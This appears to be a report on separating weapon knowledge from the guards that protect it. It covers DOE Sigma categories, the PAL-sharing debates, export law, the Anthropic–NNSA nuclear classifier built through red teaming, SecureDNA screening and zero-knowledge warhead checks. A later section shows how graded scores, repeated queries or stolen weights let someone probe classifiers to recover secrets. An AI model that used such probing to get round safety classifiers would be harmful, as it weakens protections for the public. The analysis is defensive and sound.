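The Department of Energy gives some weapon data extra protection by placing them in numbered categories called Sigmas. Access requires both a clearance and a need for that particular kind of information. The department revised the system in the August order and in a companion order of the same date, *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026).

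| Category | What it covers | Status since 5 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma 14 | Weaknesses that could allow deliberate unauthorised use of a US weapon or prevent authorised use | Active |
| Sigma 15 | The design and function of use-control systems | Active |
| Sigma 18 | Complete weapon designs and the computer codes for designing weapons | Abolished |
| Sigma 20 | Certain designs for improvised nuclear devices, and ways of making them | Active |

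Abolishing Sigma 18 did not declassify the designs. They are still Restricted Data, which is never declassified automatically and can be declassified only by the Department of Energy, according to *Classification* (2020), a chapter of the US Department of Defense's nuclear weapons handbook. The government therefore still protects its bomb designs as well as its locks, though the list of active Sigmas alone might suggest otherwise. The order doesn't give the department's reason for dropping the category.

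In 2011 the department abolished ten older Sigma categories and created Sigma 18. One of the ten, Sigma 3, had covered manufacturing techniques along with yields, the external size and weight of weapons, and plans for strikes. These have little in common except that none of them fully reveals how a weapon works. So the government once put manufacturing techniques, which this report counts as design knowledge, in the same category as operating knowledge.

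Sigma 15 does not cleanly separate use controls from the rest of a weapon's design either. The department notes that the category may include design features that are not part of any use-control system, and that it excludes some information about the design of use controls. A specialist with access to Sigma 15 may therefore learn something about the weapon as well as its use controls. How much they learn depends on the documents.

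Sigma 14 concerns a different danger, which is that someone who knows the weaknesses of a weapon's lock could be a serious threat if they got hold of the weapon, even if they had no idea how to build one. Before the department created Sigmas 14 and 15, it called such material "sensitive use control information", meaning information that would significantly help an adversary to set off a weapon without authority or to stop its owners from using it. Proving that an AI guard contained no design knowledge would therefore answer only part of the safety question, because the guard might still hold information about how someone could defeat the guard itself.

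The department's order on nuclear counterterrorism governs Sigma 20. This is reasonable because people who have to recognise a terrorist's device need some idea of what one might look like. The knowledge they need for guarding overlaps with design knowledge more than it does for someone who checks codes at a gate.

The department also controls where the data can go. It doesn't allow any Sigma data on SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information. If everyone followed this rule, an AI model trained only on documents from that network would have no Sigma data to learn from, whatever job the military gave it. (How to classify the weights of a model that had learned from secret documents is a separate problem.)

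### What allies may learn

*International cooperation*, another section of the US Code, lets the president allow officials to share secret nuclear data with allies for purposes connected with using weapons or defending against them. The permitted purposes are making defence plans, training personnel, assessing what enemies could do and developing compatible delivery systems, such as aircraft that can carry a particular bomb.

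The 1954 version prohibited officials from sharing anything that would reveal important information about the design or fabrication of a weapon's nuclear components. According to the notes in the US Code, Congress removed that prohibition in 1958, in an amendment that also authorised sharing data on delivery systems. The notes don't include a reason for the change, but using a weapon could require some design information. An engineer who adapts an aircraft to carry a bomb has to know the bomb's size, its weight and how it connects to the aircraft, even if nobody explains what happens inside.

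The conditions are stricter for data that would help a country improve its own weapons. The US Code allows exchanging such data only with a nation that has already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The recipient must therefore already know a lot, which limits how much any one disclosure can add.

In 1994, Congress created a way to share knowledge about guarding nuclear weapons with other countries. The president can approve sharing data needed to control and account for nuclear weapons and materials, or to verify a treaty. The two countries need a formal agreement, and the president must find that sharing the data would serve the security of both without unreasonable risk. The recipient does not need to have made progress in developing weapons. The provision covers data but not equipment, and it doesn't mention coded locks.

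### The argument over sharing PALs

For several decades, American officials argued about whether to give other countries permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The locks could make a foreign arsenal safer from terrorists or rogue officers, but some officials feared that sharing them would reveal too much about American weapons. Most of the public account comes from *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with officials and nuclear experts.

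In the early 1970s American scientists began secret talks with French scientists to help improve France's warheads. To get around legal barriers to sharing weapons technology, they used a method called "negative guidance", or "20 questions". The French scientists described what they were trying, and the Americans indicated whether the French were on the right track.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit of information, but 20 such answers can pick out one possibility from 2²⁰, or about a million. The method only works for people who can already list the possibilities and so know what to ask. The French could do this because they had their own weapons and designers.

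The Clinton administration refused to share permissive action links (PALs) with China in the early 1990s. Its experts feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and give China insight into how American systems worked. The United States was more open with Russia. After the Cold War, both countries declassified some warhead information so that they could exchange safety and security information faster.

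The US government debated sharing such technology with Pakistan at least twice, after Pakistan's first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of its nuclear experts supported offering PALs because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said that any country that acquired nuclear weapons should get this help, and dismissed as "nonsense" the lawyers' objection that the technology was classified. Lewis (2007) recalled in *No PALs For Paks*, a blog post on the article, that after a military coup in Pakistan in 1999, a friend had argued for declassifying basic information about PALs.

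Opponents in the administration worried that permissive action links (PALs) would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, so anything Pakistan learned might also spread. Supporters could accept that a PAL would reveal something and still argue that Pakistan already knew how to build a bomb, and that a stolen weapon was a greater danger than a slightly better one.

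Officials at the State Department and elsewhere concluded that sharing permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons, with Pakistan would violate both American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, which excludes Pakistan. A legal analysis after the 2001 attacks found that any help to Pakistan's weapons programme would be illegal, even if it consisted only of protective equipment, so the legal objection didn't depend on how much a lock reveals about a weapon's design.

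American law distinguishes between parts of a nuclear weapon and parts of the wider system around it. Under *42 USC 2121*, the president can approve transferring non-nuclear parts of a weapon only to a country that has made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. Other non-nuclear parts of a weapon system that involve Restricted Data can go to a less advanced country if they don't contribute significantly to its ability to design or make weapons. A lock inside a warhead seems to fall under the first condition, and equipment outside it under the second. In both cases, the recipient must also be contributing substantially to mutual defence with the United States under a formal agreement.

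Pakistan objected too, because its officials suspected that an American lock could hide a "kill switch" that the United States could use to turn off their weapons. Such a switch would give a foreign power control over a warhead without containing the warhead's design. To rule it out, Pakistani engineers would probably have had to take the lock apart, exposing the lock design that some American officials wanted to protect.

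The Bush administration decided not to share PALs with Pakistan, citing legal restrictions. Over six years it spent almost $100 million on other help that works outside the warhead, including training, fences, surveillance systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Even so, Pakistan was often unwilling to show the Americans how or where it used the equipment, because that could have revealed where its weapons were or how much bomb fuel it was producing.

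Nobody outside government can check how much Pakistan would have learned from a PAL, because the details are secret. The debate is good evidence that informed people considered the risk real, but it doesn't show how large the risk was.

### Why a built-in lock reveals more

A steering-wheel clamp fits many kinds of car. Its manufacturer has to know roughly how big a steering wheel is, and someone who buys the clamp learns nothing about engines. An immobiliser is harder to remove because it is part of the car's electronics, and it withholds a signal the engine needs to start. Its designers have to know which signal that is, where the wiring runs and how a thief might try to start the car without it. Someone given an immobiliser and its installation manual would learn some of this too.

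Engineers face a similar choice with nuclear weapons. According to Sanger and Broad, the delicate part of designing a PAL is burying it deep inside the weapon, so that terrorists or enemies cannot disable it. The more closely engineers integrate the lock with the weapon, the more their drawings have to describe the weapon. Drawings of a lock on a storage container reveal much less, but such a lock protects the weapon only while it is in the container.

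The sensitive knowledge is in the drawings, instructions and hardware, not in the step that compares codes. Soldiers can enter codes for years without seeing the drawings. The Department of Energy's rules reflect the risk from hardware by forbidding anyone to transfer Sigma 14 or 15 hardware outside the department without approval. The rules mention items such as training devices, testers and handling gear, which are not weapons but could be taken apart and studied.

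Officials can sometimes share the idea of a safeguard without sharing how to build it. Sanger and Broad report that the United States had previously shared ideas about such safeguards with other countries, but not the technologies. Another country's engineers can act on the idea that a weapon should require a code without seeing an American drawing, but they have to work out for themselves where the lock should go.

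The same reasoning applies to software. If engineers also want a code-checking program to detect tampering, they may connect it to sensors inside the weapon, and it will then receive data that depend on the weapon's construction. Making a guard program more capable may therefore make it harder to separate from information about the weapon's design.

### Development, production and use in export law

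Export controls apply a similar distinction to ordinary companies. In the United States, the Commerce Department regulates *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as a machine tool that might make parts for cars or missiles. The department also controls information about these items.

SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology*, guidance from a US national laboratory, explains three of the legal terms. *Development* covers the stages before serial production, such as design research, prototypes and layouts. *Production* includes manufacturing, assembly, inspection and testing. *Use* covers operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Information about development and production is close to design knowledge, while information about use is close to operating knowledge.

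The government can make finer distinctions than these. *Technology Definitions*, from DTSA, a Defense Department agency that deals with technology security, defines technology with a list that separates operation, installation, maintenance and repair, and also includes "use". A rule can therefore control information about repairing a machine without controlling the instructions for switching it on. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions of Terms* (2019) also refers to a licence exception for operation technology, which covers some training, so an exporter may be free to teach a customer to run a machine but not to explain how to make one.

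These terms classify information by the task it serves, but the same information can serve several tasks. A mechanic who overhauls an engine takes it apart, measures worn components and learns how they fit together. The law classifies this knowledge as "use" technology, but it would also help someone who wanted to copy the engine. An AI system that advises mechanics on overhauls would probably hold more design knowledge than one that only drives the car, even though both tasks legally count as "use".

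### Controlled parts in ordinary products

The State Department controls military items on the US Munitions List under a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. As of September 2026, under the Code of Federal Regulations (*22 CFR Part 120*), a listed item stays subject to these rules after "incorporation or integration" into an unlisted item, unless the regulations make an exception.

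Exporters call this the "see-through rule", because officials look through the finished product to the parts inside. In October 2020, the State Department issued guidance emphasising that a part remains controlled when it goes into a larger product, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020). *Navigating the ITAR See-Through Rule*, by the training company Learn Export Compliance, describes a whole commercial aircraft as subject to the arms rules if it contains one controlled part. The regulation is slightly narrower, providing only that the part remains controlled. The difference may not help the exporter much, because exporting the aircraft also means exporting the part.

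Suppose a mechanic replaces a civilian sensor in an airliner with a controlled military sensor that gives the same readings. The aircraft now needs an arms-export licence, even though its autopilot receives the same data as before and contains no new information about weapons. If the mechanic removes the military sensor, the aircraft no longer needs the licence, and the information in the autopilot is still the same.

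The see-through rule sensibly aims to stop people from buying a finished product and taking it apart to get at the technology inside. Visual Compliance's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* describes an earlier State Department proposal to waive the licence for some embedded parts where this was not a realistic concern. Removing the part had to make the product inoperable, and the part could not give the product a military application. The exporter also could not supply technical data for developing or producing the part. Because these conditions concern what a buyer could extract, they are closer than the rule itself to the question of what knowledge the product gives away.

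Passwords are an even clearer example. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defines "access information" as information that lets someone read encrypted technology or software, such as a decryption key or a password. If the technology needs a licence, an exporter generally needs a comparable one to send the password to someone who would use it to read the technology. The law restricts the password because it gives access to the technology, even though the password contains no engineering information and might be a random string of characters.

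An item can also contain design knowledge without being controlled, as published physics and engineering books do. A legal label on an AI system may therefore be based on its job, its components or the documents its developers used, so an investigator would still have to find out what the system had learned.

Sometimes, though, officials classify a connection between ordinary things because the connection is informative. The 1997 working group at the US Department of Energy gave the example of a chemical that is not secret, although its use in a classified process may be. The specifications of a commercial part may also reveal something about a weapon once people know that the weapon contains it. The group advised the department to classify such associations as rarely as possible, because the practice is expensive and often fails. Likewise, an AI system that orders spare parts might hold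 only catalogue numbers and delivery dates, but its records could still reveal something about a weapon if they showed which parts went into the weapon.

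## Detectors built without handing over the secret

A detector has a harder job than a coded lock because it has to react differently to dangerous and harmless material, and someone has to supply the information it needs to tell them apart. Researchers have found ways to do this without handing over the dangerous knowledge itself, which would put a recipe in the detector. They have done so for conversations about nuclear weapons, orders of artificial DNA and inspections of nuclear warheads.

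### Warning signs instead of designs

Anthropic wanted to detect when people asked its chatbot, Claude, for help with nuclear weapons. The company lacked the secret information needed to judge which conversations were dangerous, and American officials could not simply share it. Anthropic also had to keep users' conversations private from the officials.

In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the nuclear stockpile. Anthropic describes how they built a classifier together:

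1. NNSA staff spent a year *red teaming* Claude in a secure environment, which means that they deliberately tried to get dangerous answers out of it.
2. Drawing on this work, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that help to tell possible weapons development from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
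3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Starting from the NNSA's example prompts, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The officials could use everything they knew to judge Claude's answers, but they only had to release the indicators. Casinos similarly train floor staff to spot card counters by watching for players whose bets jump late in a deck. The staff can do this without knowing how to count cards.

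A list of warning signs still reveals which subjects the experts consider important. The NNSA evidently judged this risk small enough to share the list with a private company, but that doesn't mean it would consider the list safe to publish.

### What a perfect score on 80 questions is worth

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

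These percentages are enough to work out the make-up of the test. The classifier's only errors were concerning prompts that it missed, which were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all the prompts. If c is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

0.052 × c = 0.038, so c ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the test prompts were therefore concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If there were exactly 300, about 219 would have been concerning and only about 81 benign, and the classifier would have missed 11 of the concerning ones.

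The test of 81 benign prompts was too small to show that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions, although Anthropic took the perfect score to suggest this. If the classifier wrongly flags a share p of benign prompts, its chance of getting through n of them without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to about 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 81 prompts, 3/n is about 3.7%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the perfect score is compatible with a classifier that wrongly flags one benign conversation in 27.

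The difference matters because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose a classifier screens a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 concerning ones. If it catches 94.8% of the concerning ones, it will find about 95. If it also flags 3.7% of the harmless ones, reviewers will have to read 37,000 false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they will have to read 1,000. A classifier with the lower rate would flag none of 81 benign prompts about 92% of the time, but one with the higher rate would still flag none about 5% of the time.

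The test prompts may also have been easier than real conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the two sets overlapped or were very similar, the scores would be too high.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of real conversations, and it produced some false positives. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. A second tool, which summarises many flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own red teamers, who were deliberately sending concerning prompts and didn't know it was running. That is a fairer test than the synthetic one, but it doesn't show how often the classifier misses real users, because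 missed conversations aren't flagged.

### The nuclear classifier since 2025

Developers have published little about nuclear detectors since then. Anthropic planned to share its method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* releases material only after experts have reviewed it, because publications on the subject could be hazardous. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has a section on chemical and biological weapons tests but none on nuclear ones. According to the card, Anthropic's classifiers for hacking still block some benign requests because the company chose a wide safety margin.

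The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), based on workshops with nuclear security experts, explains that the NNSA's help was so useful because companies without classified information struggle to design tests for dangerous abilities or decide what counts as a risk. The update also argues that the main obstacle for a would-be bomb-maker is getting nuclear material, not knowledge, and that knowledge that is harmful by itself is harder to identify in the nuclear field than in biology or chemistry. If so, failing to detect a conversation about nuclear weapons may do less damage than failing to detect one about pathogens.

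The arrangement depends on officials and companies continuing to cooperate, because Anthropic cannot update the indicators from secret information it doesn't have. That cooperation came under strain in 2026. *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026) reports that the War Department cut Anthropic off in February after a dispute over the uses the company would allow, but that the National Security Agency was using an Anthropic model by April. The NNSA is part of the Energy Department, not the War Department.

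The ATOMIC Act, a bill in Congress, would require some of this cooperation. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, it would have the Energy Department's laboratories test the most advanced AI systems for nuclear risks, including whether they produce sensitive nuclear information. The bill would apply to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years.

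A detector also has to be switched on, since even a good classifier's test scores apply only to the conversations that pass through it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its separate filters for biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months.

### Checking DNA against an unreadable list

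Some companies make DNA to order. A customer sends a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and the company builds the molecule. To stop people from ordering parts of dangerous viruses, the company can compare each order with a list of sequences of concern.

The list is sensitive. Many of its sequences are public, but they are scattered among a vast number of harmless ones, and the list would show which sequences experts fear most. It also has to grow as scientists discover new threats. The pattern a photocopier uses to block the copying of banknotes isn't sensitive in this way, because it is of no use to a forger. The orders are sensitive too, because a customer's sequence may be a valuable trade secret. So the company should be able to check orders without seeing the list or revealing the orders to whoever keeps it.

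If the builders encoded each sequence on the list by a public rule, anyone who stole the list could apply the same rule to every known virus and look for matches. The rule therefore has to include a secret key, and the company needs a way to get its order encoded without learning the key or revealing the order.

SecureDNA, which the SecureDNA Foundation launched in late 2022, does this with a *distributed oblivious pseudorandom function*. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) describes it as the first screening system that fully preserves privacy and allows cryptographic verification. SecureDNA checks DNA orders as short as 30 letters.

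A small-number example illustrates a common way to build such a function. Suppose a public rule turns a certain dangerous sequence into the number 3, the secret key is 4, and after every step everyone divides the result by 23 and keeps only the remainder.

1. To make the list, the builders raise 3 to the power of the key. This gives 81, which leaves a remainder of 12, so the list contains 12.
2. A company receives an order for the same sequence and also turns it into 3. It picks a random number, here 2, raises 3 to that power and sends the result, 9, to a server that holds the key.
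3. The server raises 9 to the power of 4 and sends back the remainder, 6.
4. The company undoes its own random step by raising 6 to the sixth power, which leaves 12. (Squaring and then taking the sixth power gives the twelfth power, and in this small system that returns every number the rule can produce to itself.)
5. The company sends 12 to the database, which reports a match.

The key server receives only the 9, which could have come from a different sequence and a different random number. The company gets the right code but never learns the key. The database receives the code but cannot recover the sequence from it without the key. Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to try all the possibilities.

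"Distributed" means that no single server has the whole key. Here, one server could hold 1 and another 3. The first would turn the company's 9 into 9, and the second would turn it into 16. Multiplying these gives 144, which leaves the same remainder of 6.

The MIT Media Lab claims in its description of the project that "even hacking multiple servers would uncover nothing." This is plausible for a thief who gets the database and too few of the key servers. A thief who controlled enough of them could encode sequences and look them up to find out which known viruses were on the list. But the thief could not read the list itself, and would have to know a sequence already to learn that experts considered it dangerous. Even in legitimate use, the company can tell from a match that the sequence is on the list, and no screening system that gives an answer can avoid that.

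Cryptographic matching finds only exact matches. Two sequences that differ by one letter produce unrelated codes, so the builders have to decide in advance which variants to list. They need to know a good deal of biology to choose them, but the system can run the check without any of that knowledge. The MIT Media Lab adds that the database leaves out sequences that also occur in unrelated entries in GenBank, a public collection of DNA sequences. This avoids false alarms and lets the check run without a human reviewer.

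### Information barriers

Warhead inspectors face the same conflict with a physical object. If a future treaty required countries to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that each sealed container held a real warhead, but the owner would refuse to reveal the design.

The traditional proposal is an *information barrier*. An instrument measures the object, a computer analyses the measurements, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. The computer may compare the measurements with a *template*, a stored record of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

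Both sides have reason to distrust such a machine. The design knowledge is inside it and must stay there, so the owner may fear that the inspector has hidden something in it that records the measurements. The inspector may fear that the owner has rigged the light to turn green. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex and hard to certify.

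### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Their alternative comes from cryptography. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one person convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace the idea to work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston showed how to apply it to physical objects.

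An example with marbles shows how this works. Suppose a host claims that two closed cups hold the same number of marbles, but wants to keep that number, 40, secret. In private, the host puts 60 marbles into each of two buckets, enough to bring each total to 100. The inspector chooses which bucket goes with which cup, and they pour each cup into its bucket and count. Both buckets now contain 100 marbles, so the inspector knows that the cups matched. The count doesn't reveal the secret number, because the host would have made the total 100 whatever that number was.

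A host whose cups held 40 and 45 marbles could try to cheat by filling the buckets with 60 and 55. If the inspector pairs the 40 with the 60 and the 45 with the 55, both counts are 100 and the cheat works. Otherwise the counts are 95 and 105, and the host is caught. This cheat would go undetected half the time in one round, but only about 3% of the time over five rounds. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

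In the warhead version, bubbles take the place of marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and reaches a row of tubes filled with gel and tiny droplets. The neutrons turn some of the droplets into visible bubbles. Dense parts of the object block more neutrons, so the pattern of bubbles is a kind of X-ray picture. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads the tubes with the negative of the picture a genuine warhead would produce. For example, a tube that will gain 700 bubbles behind a genuine warhead starts with 500, and one that will gain 900 starts with 300. If the object matches the reference warhead, every tube ends up with about 1,200, the same as if the beam had passed through empty space.

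For a true match, the random variation in the counts does not reveal the design. The counts vary slightly because neutrons arrive at random, and if tubes behind dense parts had noisier counts, a patient inspector could map those parts from the noise alone. But the amount of variation in such counts depends only on their expected total. If a tube's expected total is 1,200, its count typically varies by about 35, whether most of its bubbles came from the preload or from the inspection. In information theory terms, the reading from a true match has zero mutual information with the design.

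The reading is featureless only when the objects match. A host that presents a fake therefore risks exposing its own secrets, because the differences between the fake and the real warhead appear in the tubes, just as the counts of 95 and 105 revealed a difference of five marbles.

### The demonstration with metal cubes

The 2014 proposal relied on calculations. Sébastien Philippe, then a graduate student at Princeton, and his colleagues later tried the method with real neutrons. In Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate a novel physical technique* (2016), he called the result "the first experimental demonstration of a physical zero-knowledge proof."

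They built a stand-in for a warhead from two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, hid it under a hood and placed seven bubble detectors behind it. Then they tested a matching object and four altered ones, measuring each ten times. For each object they calculated how often a true match would give readings at least as uneven as those they saw:

| Object under inspection | Chance of readings this uneven from a true match |
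|---|---|
| Same pattern of cubes as the reference | 47% |
| Pattern swapped from left to right | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube added | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube removed | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The matching object gave a flat reading, as the theory predicted. The hardest fake to catch had a single cube of a different metal. Inspectors using a 5% rejection threshold would have caught it, but those using a 1% threshold would have missed it. The team recommended a stricter test or more measurements for differences this small.

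The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Two objects made from different isotopes of the same element (forms with different numbers of neutrons) might also look similar in a neutron beam. Glaser, Philippe and d'Errico (2016) took up that problem in *Zero-Knowledge Differential Isotopic Comparison of Special Nuclear Materials*.

A more basic limit is that the method shows only that two objects are the same, so two identical dummies would pass. The inspectors need a reference they trust, such as a warhead they picked themselves from a missile in service.

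### If a neural network stored the template

If engineers replaced the preloaded tubes with a neural network trained on neutron pictures of real warheads, that might be more convenient. The network could learn to ignore small differences in how a warhead sits on its stand, and nobody would have to prepare a new negative for every inspection.

But someone would first have to record the pictures, which the zero-knowledge method avoids. The network's weights could then hold as much about the design as the pictures show, which is a lot. They might hold only a rough outline of the warhead or they might hold fine details, and the network's owner would have trouble finding out which. It would be safest to guard the weights like the drawings, which brings back the information barrier. The inspectors would also have to worry that the owner had trained the network to accept a particular dummy.

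If outsiders could test objects freely, they could learn the secret even if the weights were hidden. For example, if a network has learned to accept only cups with 40 marbles, someone can find that number by testing cups with different numbers of marbles. The search is faster if the detector gives graded scores. The preloaded buckets do not have this weakness, as long as the inspector sees only the agreed rounds.

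Engineers could use a network safely by giving it only the final bubble counts and training it to tell flat readings from uneven ones. They could produce all the uneven examples with metal cubes. The training data would then contain no information about a warhead, so the weights couldn't contain any either.

A network cannot easily work the way the DNA list does. The list's scrambled codes are safe to store partly because they match only what its builders listed, but people use networks to recognise things that nobody listed, such as a dangerous question worded in a new way. To do that, a network has to retain something about what makes a question dangerous, and its builders control how much it retains mainly by choosing what to train it on.

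### What a thief would get

In all of these cases, somebody had the sensitive knowledge, or at least the object. The cases differ in how much of that knowledge the builders had to put into the detector.

| Detector | What it stores | What its builders had to know | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear conversation classifier | Patterns learned from warning signs, and anything the network knew before | NNSA staff knew secrets; Anthropic's staff needed only the indicators | Clues about which subjects worry officials, and possibly the network's earlier knowledge |
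| SecureDNA's database | Scrambled codes | Biologists chose the hazards; the programmers did not need to know them | Almost nothing without the key; with it, a way to check guesses |
| Information barrier with a template | Measurements of a real warhead | The owner had to supply a genuine warhead to measure | The measurements |
| Preloaded bubble detectors | A negative picture before the inspection, and a flat count after a match | The host had to measure a warhead; the inspector needed only the agreed total | The negative picture before the inspection, and nothing after a match |
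| Network trained on neutron pictures | An unknown share of what the pictures show | The owner had to record the pictures | Possibly some features of the design |

A thief who stole the bubble detectors the night before an inspection could turn the negative back into a picture of the warhead. After a successful match the next day, the same detectors would be useless to the thief. The host therefore has to guard them only briefly, while the owner of a template has to guard it for as long as it exists.

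The classifier's entry is the least certain. The NNSA's indicators limit what Anthropic could have taught the classifier about secret designs, and questions about weapons usually contain less design knowledge than answers do. But developers often build classifiers on top of general language models. If Anthropic did so, anyone who stole the weights would also get whatever that model had already learned.

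## When a detector can help to design what it detects

A detector that stores no designs can still help someone to find one. If a person can produce candidates, the detector can pick out the ones that qualify, and the person can use its answers to decide where to look next. This is the best evidence that a system guarding against a weapon could help to make it. In 2022 an American drug company showed how this could work, using software that predicts whether a molecule is poisonous.

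Whether a detector can help someone design what it detects depends mainly on what it measures. A model that predicts the harmful property itself can guide design, but one that recognises a topic can only guide someone towards text about that topic, whether or not the design in the text would work.

### Generator, detector and search

A *generator* proposes candidates, a *detector* judges them, and a *search* uses the judgements to decide what to try next. A thief trying to open a four-digit bicycle lock uses all three. The thief's ideas about likely codes are the generator, the lock is the detector, and the plan for working through the codes is the search. The lock doesn't display its code, but anyone who tries all 10,000 possibilities will learn it.

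A good generator shortens the list of codes to try. If the thief knows that the owner used a year of birth, there are only about 100. The thief doesn't know whether a particular code is right, and the detector supplies that information. The search saves effort by ruling out codes that fail and using any hints from earlier tries. On a badly made lock, for example, each wheel may click at the right digit, so the thief can set the four wheels one at a time in at most 40 tries.

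A detector, a generator and a search can together find the code, even if none of them can find it alone. A developer who claims that a detector cannot help with design therefore has to say which generators and searches someone might combine it with.

A strong search can even work without a separate generator. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) produced realistic pictures using CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a description. Without training CLIP further, they adjusted an image at many scales, from a single block of colour up to 224 by 224 pixels, to improve the match. Earlier, similar searches had produced patterns that scored as good matches but did not look like the thing described.

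A colour picture of that size consists of 150,528 numbers. Someone who has the model's weights can work out in a single calculation how a small change to each of these numbers would affect the score. Someone who can only submit pictures and read the scores has to find this out by trial and error.

### How many tries it takes

Suppose that a detector answers only yes or no and never makes a mistake, and that each candidate has the same chance, p, of being right. Then

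average number of tries = 1/p

If p is 1 in 10,000, the search takes 10,000 tries on average. A computer that checks a million candidates a second finishes in about a hundredth of a second. If p is 10⁻¹⁸, the same computer needs about 32,000 years. The detector is perfect in both cases, so the difference comes from the generator. A generator that raised p from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰ would cut the search to less than three hours.

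These are averages, and a single search may take more or fewer tries. The chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1/p tries and 95% after 3/p.

The time each try takes also matters. If checking a candidate took a day in a laboratory, 10,000 tries would take about 27 years. A computer model that predicts the result of the laboratory test can make such a search practical, even if it is somewhat less accurate than the test.

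### Why graded scores reveal more

A hidden pattern of 20 choices, each with two options, could be any of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, patterns. If a detector indicates only whether a whole pattern is right, finding the hidden one can take that many tries.

If the detector instead gives the number of correct choices, 21 tries are always enough. The designer tests any starting pattern, notes its score, and then changes one choice at a time. If the score goes up, the designer keeps the change, and if it goes down, the designer reverses it. This takes one try for the starting pattern and at most 20 for the changes.

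| Two-way choices | Most tries with yes-or-no answers | Time at a million tries a second | Most tries with graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 1 second | 21 |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | About 13 days | 41 |
| 60 | About 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | About 36,500 years | 61 |

The French weapon scientists who played "20 questions" with their American colleagues also received yes-or-no answers, but they could ask questions that ruled out many possibilities at once. A detector that tests only complete patterns cannot answer such questions. With 20 choices, its first answer is almost certain to be "no", which rules out one pattern in a million. On average, that first answer provides about 0.00002 bits of information, compared with about 3.2 bits for the first graded answer.

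The graded search works because each choice affects the score separately, which is rarely true of real design problems. If two changes help only together and each lowers the score alone, a simple search that tries one change at a time will reject both and miss a good design. Most problems fall somewhere between the two columns of the table.

Many classifiers calculate a graded score and then turn it into a yes or no by comparing it with a threshold. How much a user can learn depends on which of these the developer reveals. If a company allows 100 tries a day and shows only the yes or no, finding the pattern of 20 choices could take almost 29 years. If it also shows the score, the user can find the pattern on the first day. Limiting tries and hiding the score don't help once someone has a copy of the weights.

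### The 2022 toxicity study

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, uses AI to look for medicines for rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked it to speak about how people might misuse such software. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to try such misuse on a computer. They and their colleagues published the result in 2022.

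The company's software had all the parts of a design tool. It generated molecules, scored them by their predicted effects on the body, and used the scores to steer towards better candidates. Normally, predicted toxicity counted against a molecule. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), from King's College London, explains that for the study the team made it count in a molecule's favour. (Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the study, works at King's.)

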